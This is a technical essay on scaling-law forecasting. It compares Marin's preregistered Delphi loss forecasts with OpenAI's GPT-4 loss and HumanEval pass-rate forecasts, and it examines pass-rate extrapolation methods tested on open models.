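A small percentage error in loss can sound more impressive than it is, because loss changes slowly as compute grows. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured, 300 times the compute lowers the loss by about 25%, so a forecast that the large model would do no better than the best small one would be wrong by about a third. Delphi's error of at most 0.2% is still small, at less than 1% of the improvement Marin had to predict.

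The error can also be expressed as compute. At Kaplan and colleagues' rate, reducing loss by 0.2% takes about 4% more compute, and reducing it by 1% takes about 22% more. The curve flattens as loss approaches its irreducible level, so the same percentage reductions take more compute there.

Random differences between runs also affect the result, and Marin's release includes several random seeds for the held-out large models. These differences matter when the forecast error is so small. If the losses of repeated runs differ by 0.1%, for example, no forecast can reliably be much more accurate than that.

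The forecast gives the error for only one target, so it doesn't support Hall's general description of Delphi as letting Marin predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. A statistical range around the prediction would help, but the usual methods of calculating one are unreliable here. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when the curve extends beyond the compute in the fit. The intervals depend on the formula being correct and the errors following a bell curve, and extrapolation tends to break both assumptions. A record of several forecasts is a better guide to the likely error, and Marin has begun to build one.

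### The mixture-of-experts forecasts

Marin's next forecasts were for mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a large number of small networks called experts. A component called the router chooses a few experts for each token, so the model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Marin trained its first large model of this kind on a trillion tokens with about 10²³ FLOP. The model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active for any one token.

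Marin needed a separate forecast for this model because the Delphi curve would not have worked for its new design, even though the two runs used about the same compute. Hall puts the new design's theoretical speedup over the Delphi recipe at 6.7 times, although the gain was only 3.6 times on the chips Marin used.

In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) reports that Marin registered a loss forecast of 2.252 before the run began, in about April 2026. The final loss was lower, and Hall reports that it was within 1% of the forecast, so it was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

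A loss lower than forecast means a better model, but it is still a forecast error. Most faults in a large run raise the loss, so a fault is an unlikely explanation. The settings may have suited the large model better than the small ones, or the fitted curve may have flattened too early. Ordinary noise could also explain the error. In the invented example for GPT-4, a mistake of 0.01 bits in one small model's loss changed the forecast by more than 1%, although that forecast extrapolated much further.

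If Marin's models keep reaching lower losses than forecast, the method has a bias, and Marin could correct for it. A cautious forecaster might also register a number that is easy to beat. Preregistration doesn't prevent this, but outsiders with the results of the small runs can check for it by fitting the curve themselves. Marin has released the data behind every chart in its Delphi write-up, with links to the training logs.

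A third model, Snowball, had 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 tokens per active parameter. The 129-billion-parameter model trained on about 60 per active parameter. Dial reports that Snowball also came within 1% of its target and that neither run had any loss spikes. Because the two models used similar amounts of compute but very different ratios of tokens to active parameters, Marin's accuracy is less likely to have been specific to one ratio.

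But Marin also chose designs it expected to be predictable. Dial writes that a public forecast "only means something" if the team works on the forecast and picks an architecture it trusts to scale. For the 535-billion-parameter model, any major departure from the two earlier designs had to offer enough of an advantage to justify losing the evidence that those designs were stable. The small errors therefore apply to designs Marin had already studied closely, and a new architecture could be harder to forecast.

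### A forecast that may be harder to judge

Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast based on runs 300 times smaller. The forecast was of the model's loss on Paloma, a public collection of texts from many sources. Marin posted the forecast on GitHub and streamed the training results live.

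Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance because Marin intended to keep improving the model during the run. This makes the forecast a weaker test of the scaling law. The forecast has clearly failed if the model does worse than predicted, but the improvements could explain a better result, or could hide an error in the law by cancelling it out.

Marin changed the run along the way. Dial's chart of the training loss marks an update to the data mixture, a planned second phase of data and two increases in the length of text the model could process at once. Changes in data can raise or lower the training loss without making the model better or worse. For example, Dial warns against comparing Snowball's training loss with that of the 129-billion-parameter model because Snowball trained on more code, which is easier to predict. Measuring the loss on Paloma avoids part of this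 problem because the test text stays the same, but new training data can still change how well the model predicts that text.

In early September, about two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was "lining up with our predictions". This was an encouraging sign about the training system, but it was too early to test a forecast of the final score. Pretraining ended on 5 November. A forecaster could separate the two questions by registering a prediction for the original recipe, stating the estimated effect of each change in advance, and registering a revised prediction after the change.

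### Delphi's benchmark projections

Marin also used Delphi to project scores on the benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Each forecast had two steps, and the first predicted a measure that improves smoothly with compute. For multiple-choice questions, this measure is the log probability the model assigns to an answer. For tasks where the model writes its own answer, it is the loss per byte of text.

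The second step converts this measure into a score using an S-shaped curve, which Marin fitted to models from outside the suite. Marin could not have fitted it to the small Delphi models used in the loss fit, because they are all below about 10²¹ FLOP, where scores stay close to chance even while the underlying probabilities improve.

This solution assumes that Delphi models convert better probabilities into correct answers at the same rate as models that other developers trained on different data. If the outside models had seen more worked mathematics problems, for instance, they might solve more GSM8K problems at the same loss per byte. Because the curve is S-shaped, a small error in the first step makes little difference to the score where the curve is flat but can change it considerably where the curve is steep.

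The 0.2% error applies only to the loss forecast. Marin's model cards describe the method for projecting benchmark scores but give no error for those projections, so they shouldn't be assumed to be as accurate. Gadre and colleagues had also found scores harder to predict than loss. They predicted the error rate of their two large models from experiments with 20 times less compute, a much smaller extrapolation than for loss, and they predicted only the average over many tasks. Predictions that are too high on some tasks and too low on others can cancel out in an average.

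### Comparison with OpenAI's forecast

The table compares the Delphi and GPT-4 forecasts, using Epoch AI's estimate for the similar Claude 3 Opus as a stand-in for GPT-4's compute.

| | GPT-4 | Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the target model | About 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (rough estimate) | 10²³ FLOP |
| Compute of the largest model in the fit | About 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP (rough estimate) | About 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
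| Extrapolation distance | About 10,000 | About 300 |
| Published error | None | Within 0.2% |
| Timing of the forecast | Early in the run, by OpenAI's account | Preregistered |
| Training data | Undisclosed | Public sources, with code to rebuild the mixture |
| Small models | Unreleased | Available to download |

OpenAI's forecast extrapolated much further than Delphi's. If the estimates are right, the largest Delphi model used only about 60 times as much compute as the largest model in OpenAI's fit, and GPT-4 used about 160 times as much as the largest Delphi model. Delphi's success therefore can't show that a curve would have held all the way to GPT-4. The 535-billion-parameter model used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, but its forecast also extrapolated by a factor of only about 300 in compute.

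Marin's result is much more precise evidence than OpenAI's chart. An error of 0.2% at GPT-4's loss would be about 0.0024 bits per word, or one two-thousandth of the chart's height, which is far too small to see. Marin published its error as a number, and anyone with enough computing power can remeasure the Delphi models' losses, including on new text.

Unlike OpenAI's private code, a public collection such as Paloma may well overlap with training data from the internet. Outsiders can search Marin's training data for test passages, which reduces this risk.

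Delphi makes OpenAI's 2023 claim more plausible. Marin, with ten full-time staff, forecast loss accurately over a distance of 300, and OpenAI had far more money and people with which to forecast over a longer one. But Marin could draw on three more years of research, including training methods that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Its result doesn't show whether OpenAI's small models were equally well tuned, or how large OpenAI's error was.

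## The forecast of GPT-4's coding pass rate

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's ability to write working programs, predicting its performance on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On its web page, OpenAI described this as a step from predicting loss towards predicting "more interpretable metrics" and wrote that it was starting to develop the method.

### HumanEval

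*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, to test Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public code. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, often with a few examples. The model writes the rest. Software then runs the function on a set of tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and the attempt passes only if the function gets every test right.

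Earlier benchmarks often compared a model's code with a reference solution. This works badly because correct solutions to the same problem can look very different. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on a standard measure of similarity to the reference. They wrote all the problems by hand because Codex's training data included a large share of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many existing problems.

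A model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its pass rate on a problem is the probability that a single attempt passes. Chen and colleagues give three examples for a Codex model with 12 billion parameters:

| Problem | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 |
| Add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list | 0.17 |
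| Decode text that was encoded by rotating its characters in groups of three | 0.005 |

Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one attempt each (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 attempts each, where one passing attempt was enough (pass@100). OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 used the pass rate for single attempts.

Pass rates also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. For a mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. OpenAI did not publish the temperature it used for the forecast.

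### The steps of the forecast

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups, based on how well smaller models did on them. Equal groups would have had about 25 problems each. For each group, OpenAI measured the smaller models' pass rates, fitted a curve to them and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. The formula was

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

where E means the average over the problems in the group, C is training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the smaller models. The average of the logarithms is called the mean log pass rate. Pass rates are at most 1, so their logarithms are zero or negative, and the minus sign makes the measure positive. As with loss, lower is better. A model that always passes would score zero.

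C equals 1 for GPT-4, so the forecast is α. Because the formula has no constant like the irreducible loss, it implies that a model with enough compute would solve every problem on every attempt.

OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information it had before training began. It could have written them down at any point during the run, and it has not published the record. OpenAI credits Mo Bavarian and Benjamin Sokolowsky as co-leads for capability prediction. Bavarian had also worked on the HumanEval paper.

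OpenAI extrapolated the pass rate over about a thousandfold increase in compute, roughly a tenth of the factor for the loss forecast, probably because the fit needed models large enough to write some working programs. If GPT-4 used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandth of that would train a model of about 11.5 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the size of the largest Codex model. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters trained on much less code, solved about 11% of HumanEval, so the largest models in OpenAI's fit could probably solve a fair number of the easier problems.

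Other researchers have sometimes confused the compute figure for predicting GPT-4's loss with the one for predicting its coding pass rate. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-4's performance on tasks as predictable with less than a ten-thousandth of its compute, but that figure is for loss.

### Why the formula uses a logarithm

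A program is a sequence of tokens. The probability that a model writes a particular program is the probability of the first token, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of the model's penalties on each token, and the loss is the average of these penalties.

Suppose a problem has only one correct program, which is 100 tokens long. If the model's average penalty on those tokens is 0.02 nats, the total is 2 nats, and the pass rate is e^(−2), or 13.5%. If a larger model has an average penalty of 0.0071 nats, the total falls to 0.71 nats and the pass rate rises to 49%. The average penalty falls by only 0.0129 nats, but the pass rate more than triples because the model has to get all 100 tokens right.

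Hu and colleagues use this argument to derive a formula like OpenAI's. If the penalty on each token falls as a power law with the same exponent, the total penalty also follows a power law. The derivation also assumes that one correct program is much more likely than the others and that the irreducible loss on its tokens is close to zero. These assumptions are only roughly true. Hu and colleagues point out that a problem is likely to have several workable solutions. OpenAI gave no derivation and described the power law as approximate.

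The logarithm also makes progress visible on problems that a model nearly always fails. If the pass rate on one problem rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the average over 25 problems rises by less than 0.04 percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, that improvement counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

An ordinary average can also change smoothly with scale. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's pass@1 followed an S-shaped curve as the models got larger. But such a curve is hard to extend from its lower end, because the scores there are all close to zero and barely show where the steep part begins.

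### The cost of measuring low pass rates

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a model fails every attempt at a single problem, its mean log pass rate for the whole group is minus infinity, however well it does on the other problems. OpenAI therefore used only combinations of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once "given some large sample budget", the size of which it did not disclose.

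The number of attempts has to be large. If a model has a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 on a problem, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

so there is a 37% chance of seeing no success at all. Raising the chance of a success to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. The requirement is harder to meet for a whole group. With 23 problems, all with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 attempts at each would solve every one is about 1 in 38,000. It would take about 6,100 attempts per problem, or 140,000 programs in total, to have a 95% chance of solving them all. A forecaster would have to repeat this for every model in the fit.

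van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, compare the problem to playing a slot machine. A player who loses 100 bets in a row can tell that the machine probably pays out less than 1% of the time, but not whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.01%. The difference hardly affects the player's expected winnings. It has a large effect on the logarithm, which changes by 2.3 for every factor of ten.

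Keeping only the problems that a model happens to solve also introduces a bias. Suppose a model's true pass rate on a problem is 1 in 5,000. In 1,000 attempts it has an 18% chance of at least one success, and if it does succeed, its measured pass rate is at least 1 in 1,000, five times too high. If it fails, the forecaster drops the problem or the model, so no underestimate offsets the overestimate. This makes the weakest models look better than they are, so the fitted curve is too flat and the forecast for the large model is too low. Making more attempts per problem reduces the bias, and OpenAI may have made many.

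There is a way to avoid the bias, which is to keep sampling until the first success instead of stopping at a fixed number. If the first success comes on attempt K, van Opheusden and colleagues estimate the logarithm of the pass rate as

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or as zero if the first attempt succeeds. For a success on the fourth attempt, the estimate is −1.83. A single estimate is rough, but the estimates are correct on average for any pass rate above zero. The method uses few attempts on easy problems and many on hard ones, because the expected number of attempts is one divided by the pass rate. It doesn't make hard problems cheap. A problem with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 still takes 100,000 attempts on average.

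### A worked example

OpenAI did not publish α or k, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose α is 0.71 and k is 0.15 for one group of problems. The last column of the table raises e to the negative of the measure to convert it back into a pass rate, which is the geometric mean of the pass rates in the group.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | −Mean log pass rate | Geometric-mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|
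| 10⁻⁶ | 5.64 | 0.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.99 | 1.8% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 10⁻³ (largest small model) | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 10⁻² | 1.42 | 24% |
| 10⁻¹ | 1.00 | 37% |
| 1 (GPT-4) | 0.71 | 49% |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the mean negative log pass rate by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. Between the largest of the small models and GPT-4, this measure falls from 2.0 to 0.71, and the geometric-mean pass rate rises from 13.5% to 49%.

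Simpler ways of extending the trend are less accurate than OpenAI's formula. From 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ of GPT-4's compute, the pass rate rises by 7.6 percentage points. If it rose by that much with each tenfold increase in compute, it would reach only 36% at GPT-4's scale. The pass rate also more than doubles over that step, and if it kept growing by the same factor, it would reach about 160%, which is impossible. OpenAI's formula can't give a pass rate above 100%, and it allows for slower growth near that limit.

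The forecast is quite sensitive to the slope, k. If the value at 10⁻³ stays at 2.0, the forecast is 44% when k is 0.13 and 54% when k is 0.17. A forecaster needs accurate pass rates from the weakest models to estimate the slope well, but those pass rates take the most compute to measure.

### Mean log pass rate and the HumanEval score

OpenAI forecast a measure based on the geometric mean of pass rates across problems, whereas the HumanEval score it published for GPT-4, 67.0%, is the ordinary average over all 164 problems. If a model has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two problems, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.3.

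The gap between the average pass rate and the geometric mean can be much wider when the problems differ more in difficulty. On the three Codex examples, the average is 36% and the geometric mean is 9%. The hardest problem, with a pass rate of 0.5%, accounts for about three-quarters of the mean log pass rate. Doubling that pass rate to 1% would raise the average by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it would raise the geometric mean from 9.1% to 11.5%.

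A correct forecast of the mean log pass rate doesn't determine the average pass rate. The average can't be lower than the geometric mean, but it can be much higher. In the worked example, GPT-4's geometric mean is 49%. If the group has 23 problems, GPT-4 could have a pass rate of about 49% on each of them. It could also solve 22 of them every time and the last about once in 12 million attempts, for an average of 96%. The second case is extreme, but it fits the formula as well as the first does.

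Sorting problems by difficulty helps because the average and the geometric mean nearly agree when all the pass rates in a group are similar. This is a good reason for OpenAI's choice of measure. For two problems with pass rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.50 and the geometric mean is 0.49. However, OpenAI sorted the problems by how smaller models did on them, and problems that are equally hard for small models may not be equally hard for GPT-4.

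OpenAI's formula is for only one group of problems. To forecast the published score, someone would also have to forecast the other groups, estimate how widely the pass rates in each group would vary, and make some assumption about the 15 hardest problems. Those problems are 9% of the benchmark, so even a perfect forecast for the other 149 would leave the score uncertain by up to 9 percentage points.

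OpenAI's technical report gives the formula and explains that it covers a subset of the problems. The company's web page mentions only "the pass rate on a subset of the HumanEval dataset", which most readers would take for an ordinary percentage.

### The results

OpenAI plotted the result for only one of the six groups, the third easiest. It labelled the chart "Capability prediction on 23 coding problems", so the chart covers 14% of HumanEval. GPT-4's performance is close to the dotted line showing the forecast, and OpenAI called the predictions for this group very accurate.

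OpenAI wrote that the predictions for the other five groups did "almost as well". The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI gave no figures for these errors and did not say whether GPT-4 did better or worse than forecast on the remaining four groups.

A reader can't recover a precise error from the chart, for the same reason as with the loss forecast. In the worked example, the measure runs from 5.64 for the smallest model to 0.71 for GPT-4. An error of 0.1 for GPT-4 would take up about 2% of that range but change the forecast pass rate by about 5 percentage points.

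OpenAI also found that 25% of HumanEval, or about 41 problems, overlapped with GPT-4's training set. Chen and colleagues had written the problems by hand to keep them out of Codex's training data, but they released HumanEval on GitHub in 2021, where it could end up in the training data of later models. Without the overlapping problems, GPT-4's score was 65.58% instead of 67.0%. OpenAI did not say whether it removed these problems from the forecast. If it left them in, memorised solutions could have made GPT-4 do better than extrapolation from smaller models would suggest. The small change in the overall score suggests a modest effect, although it could be larger in a group of 23 problems.

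### Why GPT-4 may have fallen short on the easiest problems

The forecast was worst on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 should have done best. OpenAI offered no explanation, but a plausible one is that the formula lacks a constant. For example, if a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute passes the easiest problems 85% of the time, the measure is 0.16. With k at 0.3, the formula predicts 0.02 for GPT-4, or a pass rate of 98%. But if a few problems have unclear descriptions or faulty tests that add 0.03 to the measure at any scale, GPT-4 would score 0.05, or 95%. The pass rate would be only 3 percentage points below the forecast, but the measure would be two and a half times as high as predicted.

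The same 0.03 would hardly matter for a harder group. In the worked example, it would raise the measure from 0.71 to 0.74 and lower the pass rate from 49% to 48%. OpenAI included an irreducible term in its formula for loss. A similar term might have improved the coding forecast for easy problems, but it would have added a constant to estimate from a few noisy results.

A single problem could also have caused the shortfall. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse with scale. If GPT-4's pass rate on one easy problem were 30% when the trend implied 95%, the measure for a group of 25 would rise by about 0.05. That increase is more than twice the forecast for the easiest group in this example, but about 6% of the forecast for the plotted group in the worked example.

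The way OpenAI formed the groups may have contributed too. Any set of small models will do unusually well on some problems by chance, perhaps because their training data happened to contain something similar. Sorting by the small models' results puts many of those problems in the easiest group. GPT-4 wouldn't share all of this luck, so it would tend to do worse there than a curve fitted to the small models implies. If this effect was important, GPT-4 should have done better than forecast on the hardest of the six groups, but only OpenAI could check this.

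For anyone using such forecasts for safety, overestimating a model's performance on easy problems may be embarrassing, but it is less dangerous than failing to predict a new ability.

### The choice of which group to show

OpenAI did not explain how it picked the group for the chart, or whether it did so before seeing the results. If it chose the group with the smallest error, the chart makes the method look better than it was. If the errors for six groups were independent and followed a bell curve, the smallest would typically be about a fifth of the error for a group chosen at random. The real errors were probably related because every fit used the same models, which would weaken the effect.

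There are good reasons to show a group near the middle. On the hardest problems, some small models succeed so rarely that their pass rates are poorly known. On the easiest, most models are near 100%, which leaves little to forecast. The third-easiest group avoids both difficulties. OpenAI described it as part of the set for which it could accurately estimate the pass rates of several smaller models, which suggests that OpenAI chose the group because the measurements were good. It also disclosed that the group was one of six and that the forecast for the easiest group was less accurate, which it could have left out if it only wanted to impress readers.

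This justifies using the group as an illustration, but not leaving out the other results. Five more charts, or a table with a forecast and a result for each group, would have fitted easily in a 98-page paper. They would also have revealed little more about GPT-4's design than the published chart did.

### The problems left out

The omission of the 15 hardest problems is more serious, because they are the ones most likely to involve abilities that small models lack. A forecast based on mean log pass rate can cover only problems that every model in the fit solves at least occasionally. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the formula can be used to predict when a larger one will solve it half the time, but it can't be fitted to problems that no small model ever solves. People who worry about sudden new abilities in large models mostly worry about cases like this.

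OpenAI had little choice but to leave out problems with a measured pass rate of zero. It wrote that very low pass rates are "difficult or impossible to estimate". A forecaster could replace each zero with a small number, such as one success in twice the number of attempts, but that choice would largely determine the slope of the curve. Excluding these problems and reporting their number was more honest than making up values for them, and it told readers which part of the benchmark the forecast did not cover.

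Even among the 149 problems that OpenAI kept, forecasts for the harder groups probably rested on weaker evidence. When a small model fails to solve a problem, the forecaster can drop the problem, which makes the group easier than intended, or drop the model, which removes a point from the low end of the curve and narrows the range of compute that the fit covers. In the worked example, if only models at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ remained, an error of 0.1 in the measure for the smaller one would change k by about 0.015 and the forecast by about 4 percentage points. With models down to 10⁻⁶, the same error in the smallest model's result would change the forecast by less than 1 percentage point.

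### The hypothesis about all problems

OpenAI hypothesised that the power law holds for all the problems in HumanEval, including those it had left out. It had not tested this, and could not have done so directly, because the hardest problems, which it had left out, were difficult to measure. It presumably meant that the law holds for averages over problems, because it had just noted that some individual problems may go against the trend.

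The idea is reasonable because if a model's loss on each token falls smoothly, the probability of a correct program should also rise smoothly, long before anyone sees a success. A problem with a pass rate of one in a million would then be on the same kind of curve as one with a pass rate of one in ten, and researchers would miss its progress only because they couldn't draw enough samples. OpenAI also labelled the claim a hypothesis, which could be tested later with more attempts or better small models.

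But the law can't hold exactly for every problem and also for their average, unless all the problems improve at the same rate. Consider two invented problems, one with k = 0.2 and the other with k = 0.1, that both have a −log(pass rate) of 2.0 at a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A power law fitted to their average at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ of GPT-4's compute gives a forecast of 0.67 for GPT-4, or a geometric-mean pass rate of 51%. The true average is 0.75, or 47%. The forecast pass rate is too high because the problem that improves more slowly makes up more of the average as compute grows, so the average falls more slowly than the fitted law predicts. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with several steps, where the hardest step eventually limits progress.

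This error would be larger if a single fit covered both easy and hard problems, which is another reason to split them into six groups, as OpenAI did. The error would also make GPT-4 score below the forecast, as it did on the easiest group, but OpenAI's results are too sparse to show whether this was the cause.

The hypothesis is hard for outsiders to test on GPT-4 itself because OpenAI did not release the small models or say which problems were in each group. Researchers have since tested similar formulas on open models, but with a different measure. In their fits to whole benchmarks, Hu and colleagues average the pass rates first and then take the logarithm. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) does the same. For the three Codex examples, averaging first gives 1.03, whereas OpenAI's measure gives 2.39. Schaeffer and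 colleagues also add an irreducible term, which OpenAI's formula lacked.

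## Pass-rate forecasts tested on open models

Other researchers have tested formulas like OpenAI's on models they could inspect, mostly over much smaller increases in compute. In the one study that tested how far such forecasts can extend, they were reliable over about a hundredfold increase, while OpenAI's forecast covered a thousandfold increase.

### Sampling until a model succeeds

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, with about 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. One series learned from code and the other from a mix of code and general text. They fitted curves to the six smaller models in each series and forecast the pass rates of the largest.

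Their method for measuring low pass rates, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to a problem until a set number, r, have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They stopped after 10,000 attempts on a HumanEval problem and 100,000 on other tasks, which let them detect pass rates of around one in 100,000.

They set r as low as 1 or 2 to save computation, which makes the estimate too high on average. With r = 1 and a true pass rate of 1%, a success on the first attempt gives an estimate of 100%, and the average estimate is 4.7%. Dividing r − 1 by K − 1 would remove the bias, but it needs at least two successes. The bias may have been smaller in practice. The pass rates they list for two example problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, so they seem to have sampled at least some problems a fixed number of times.

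The formula they fitted was

−log(pass rate) = c × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters. Because they increased the training data in proportion to N, compute grew as N², and the formula is also a power law in compute, as OpenAI's was.

### The 0.05% error

Hu and colleagues report an error of 0.05% on HumanEval, where they forecast a pass rate of 5.987% for the largest code model and measured 5.990%. This is the most accurate of the eight forecasts in the table, which gives errors as a percentage of the measured pass rate.

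| Test and training data | Measured pass rate | One curve for the whole test | A curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.99% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.35% | 0.38% (9% too high) | 0.35% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | 0.24% (9% too low) | 0.31% (19% too high) |

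Date Understanding asks models to work out dates, and Emoji Movie asks them to name films from emoji descriptions.

A single curve did poorly on HumanEval because the problems differ so much in difficulty. On one easy problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, leaving little room to rise further. On a harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.8% of the time. The average of the two mostly reflects the easy problem, so a curve fitted to it can keep rising quickly after the pass rate on the easy problem has nearly reached 100%.

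They therefore fitted a curve to each problem and averaged the forecasts. Some hard problems had too few successes for this, so they relied on the models' loss on a reference solution instead. They used the easier problems to learn how this loss relates to the pass rate, then predicted the largest model's loss on each hard problem and converted it into a pass rate. The new method reduced the error on three of the four rows in the table but doubled it on Emoji Movie.

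The 0.05% error must also be partly luck. It amounts to 0.003 percentage points, and chance would probably shift the measured average by several times that, even with 10,000 attempts at every problem. The errors of 2% to 19% in the other rows are a better guide to the method's accuracy.

The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the next largest. Hu and colleagues write that they made the forecast before training the model, but they published the forecast and the result together.

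### Tasks that improve faster than the formula predicts

Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight tasks that require learning an unfamiliar pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, performance improved faster than a power law as the models grew. A power-law forecast from small models would be too low on these tasks, and the error would grow the further it extrapolated. Each task had only 20 questions, so the curves are rough.

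They suggest that a model may have more than one way to solve a task. Suppose one method has a −log(pass rate) of 2.5·C^(−0.05) and another has C^(−0.2), where C is the model's compute as a fraction of the target's, and that each model's pass rate is that of the better method. The first method is better up to about 1/450 of the target's compute. Models with between a millionth and a thousandth of the target's compute would have pass rates of 0.7% to 2.9%, and a power law fitted to them would predict 8% for the target. The target would reach 37% using the second method.

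The evidence for this explanation is weak. A formula with two methods fitted the five curves better than a power law, but it has more constants to adjust, and Hu and colleagues call their own check superficial. Whatever the cause, the curves cast doubt on OpenAI's hypothesis that its power law holds for every problem in HumanEval. If the 15 problems OpenAI left out behave like these tasks, a large model could start solving them much sooner than the law implies.

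### A back-test on Pythia

Schaeffer and colleagues tested longer-range forecasts with Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They randomly chose 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each model and problem they drew at least 16,384 answers, and up to twice as many if successes were rare, for a total of about 900 million. They estimated that the computing for GSM8K cost over $112,000, but their calculation uses ten times as many answers per problem as they report drawing, so the true figure is probably about a tenth of that.

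Their formula for the pass rate with k attempts is

−log(average pass@k) = E + A/C^α

where C is training compute and E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each k. Unlike OpenAI's formula, it averages the pass rates before taking the logarithm, and it includes an irreducible term, E.

Averaging pass rates first lets researchers keep problems that a model never solves, but hard problems then have little effect on the average. In Hu and colleagues' pair of HumanEval problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average pass rate would fall only from 40.3% to 39.8% if the model never solved the harder problem.

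To back-test the formula, the researchers hid the result of the 12-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, which used 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. They fitted the formula to models below a compute limit, predicted the hidden result, and repeated this with different limits. On GSM8K, forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts were reliable only if the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, it had to use at least about a thirtieth.

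"Reliable" here means an error of about 10% in −log(average pass rate) for 1 or 100 attempts. At low pass rates, that is a fairly large error in the score. If the true pass rate were 2%, the forecast could be 1.4% or 3%. For 10,000 attempts, the percentage errors were much larger but may matter less, because the models solve nearly all the GSM8K problems at least once. If the true pass rate were 98%, even a 100% error in −log(average pass rate) would give a forecast of 96%.

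The fits also show that the irreducible term may mean little. For single attempts at GSM8K, E was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute could raise the average pass rate above e^(−2), or 13.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a formula with separate terms for model size and data, like Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss. Its irreducible term was 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2.1%. Later models solve almost all of GSM8K, so neither ceiling is a limit set by the test. The second formula fit the existing results more closely than the first, but its forecasts were not much better.

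Allowing more attempts lowered E, which was close to zero by about 100 attempts on GSM8K. More attempts also raised the exponent α, from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. On MATH, which is harder, E was still about 0.45 with 10,000 attempts, which corresponds to a pass-rate ceiling of 64%.

### Reference solutions

Both benchmarks come with a worked solution to each problem. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the probability that a model would write the reference solution word for word, averaged this over the problems, and used it in place of compute:

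−log(average pass@k) = E + A × [−log(average reference probability)]^κ

On GSM8K, the constants in this formula hardly changed even when the fit was limited to models with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. The constants in the compute-based formula stabilized only once the fit included models with about a hundredth of the target's compute.

The researchers are puzzled that one particular solution is so informative when a problem can have a vast number of correct ones, and they don't explain it. Part of the answer may be that the probability a model assigns to the reference solution can be calculated exactly, without sampling. Even a model that fails 16,384 times in a row assigns that solution some probability.

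The formula also leaves less variation for the fit to account for. Two models trained with equal compute can differ in ability because one was trained on too little data or its training was stopped early. These differences look like noise in a formula based on compute, but they probably raise or lower the reference probability and the pass rate together.

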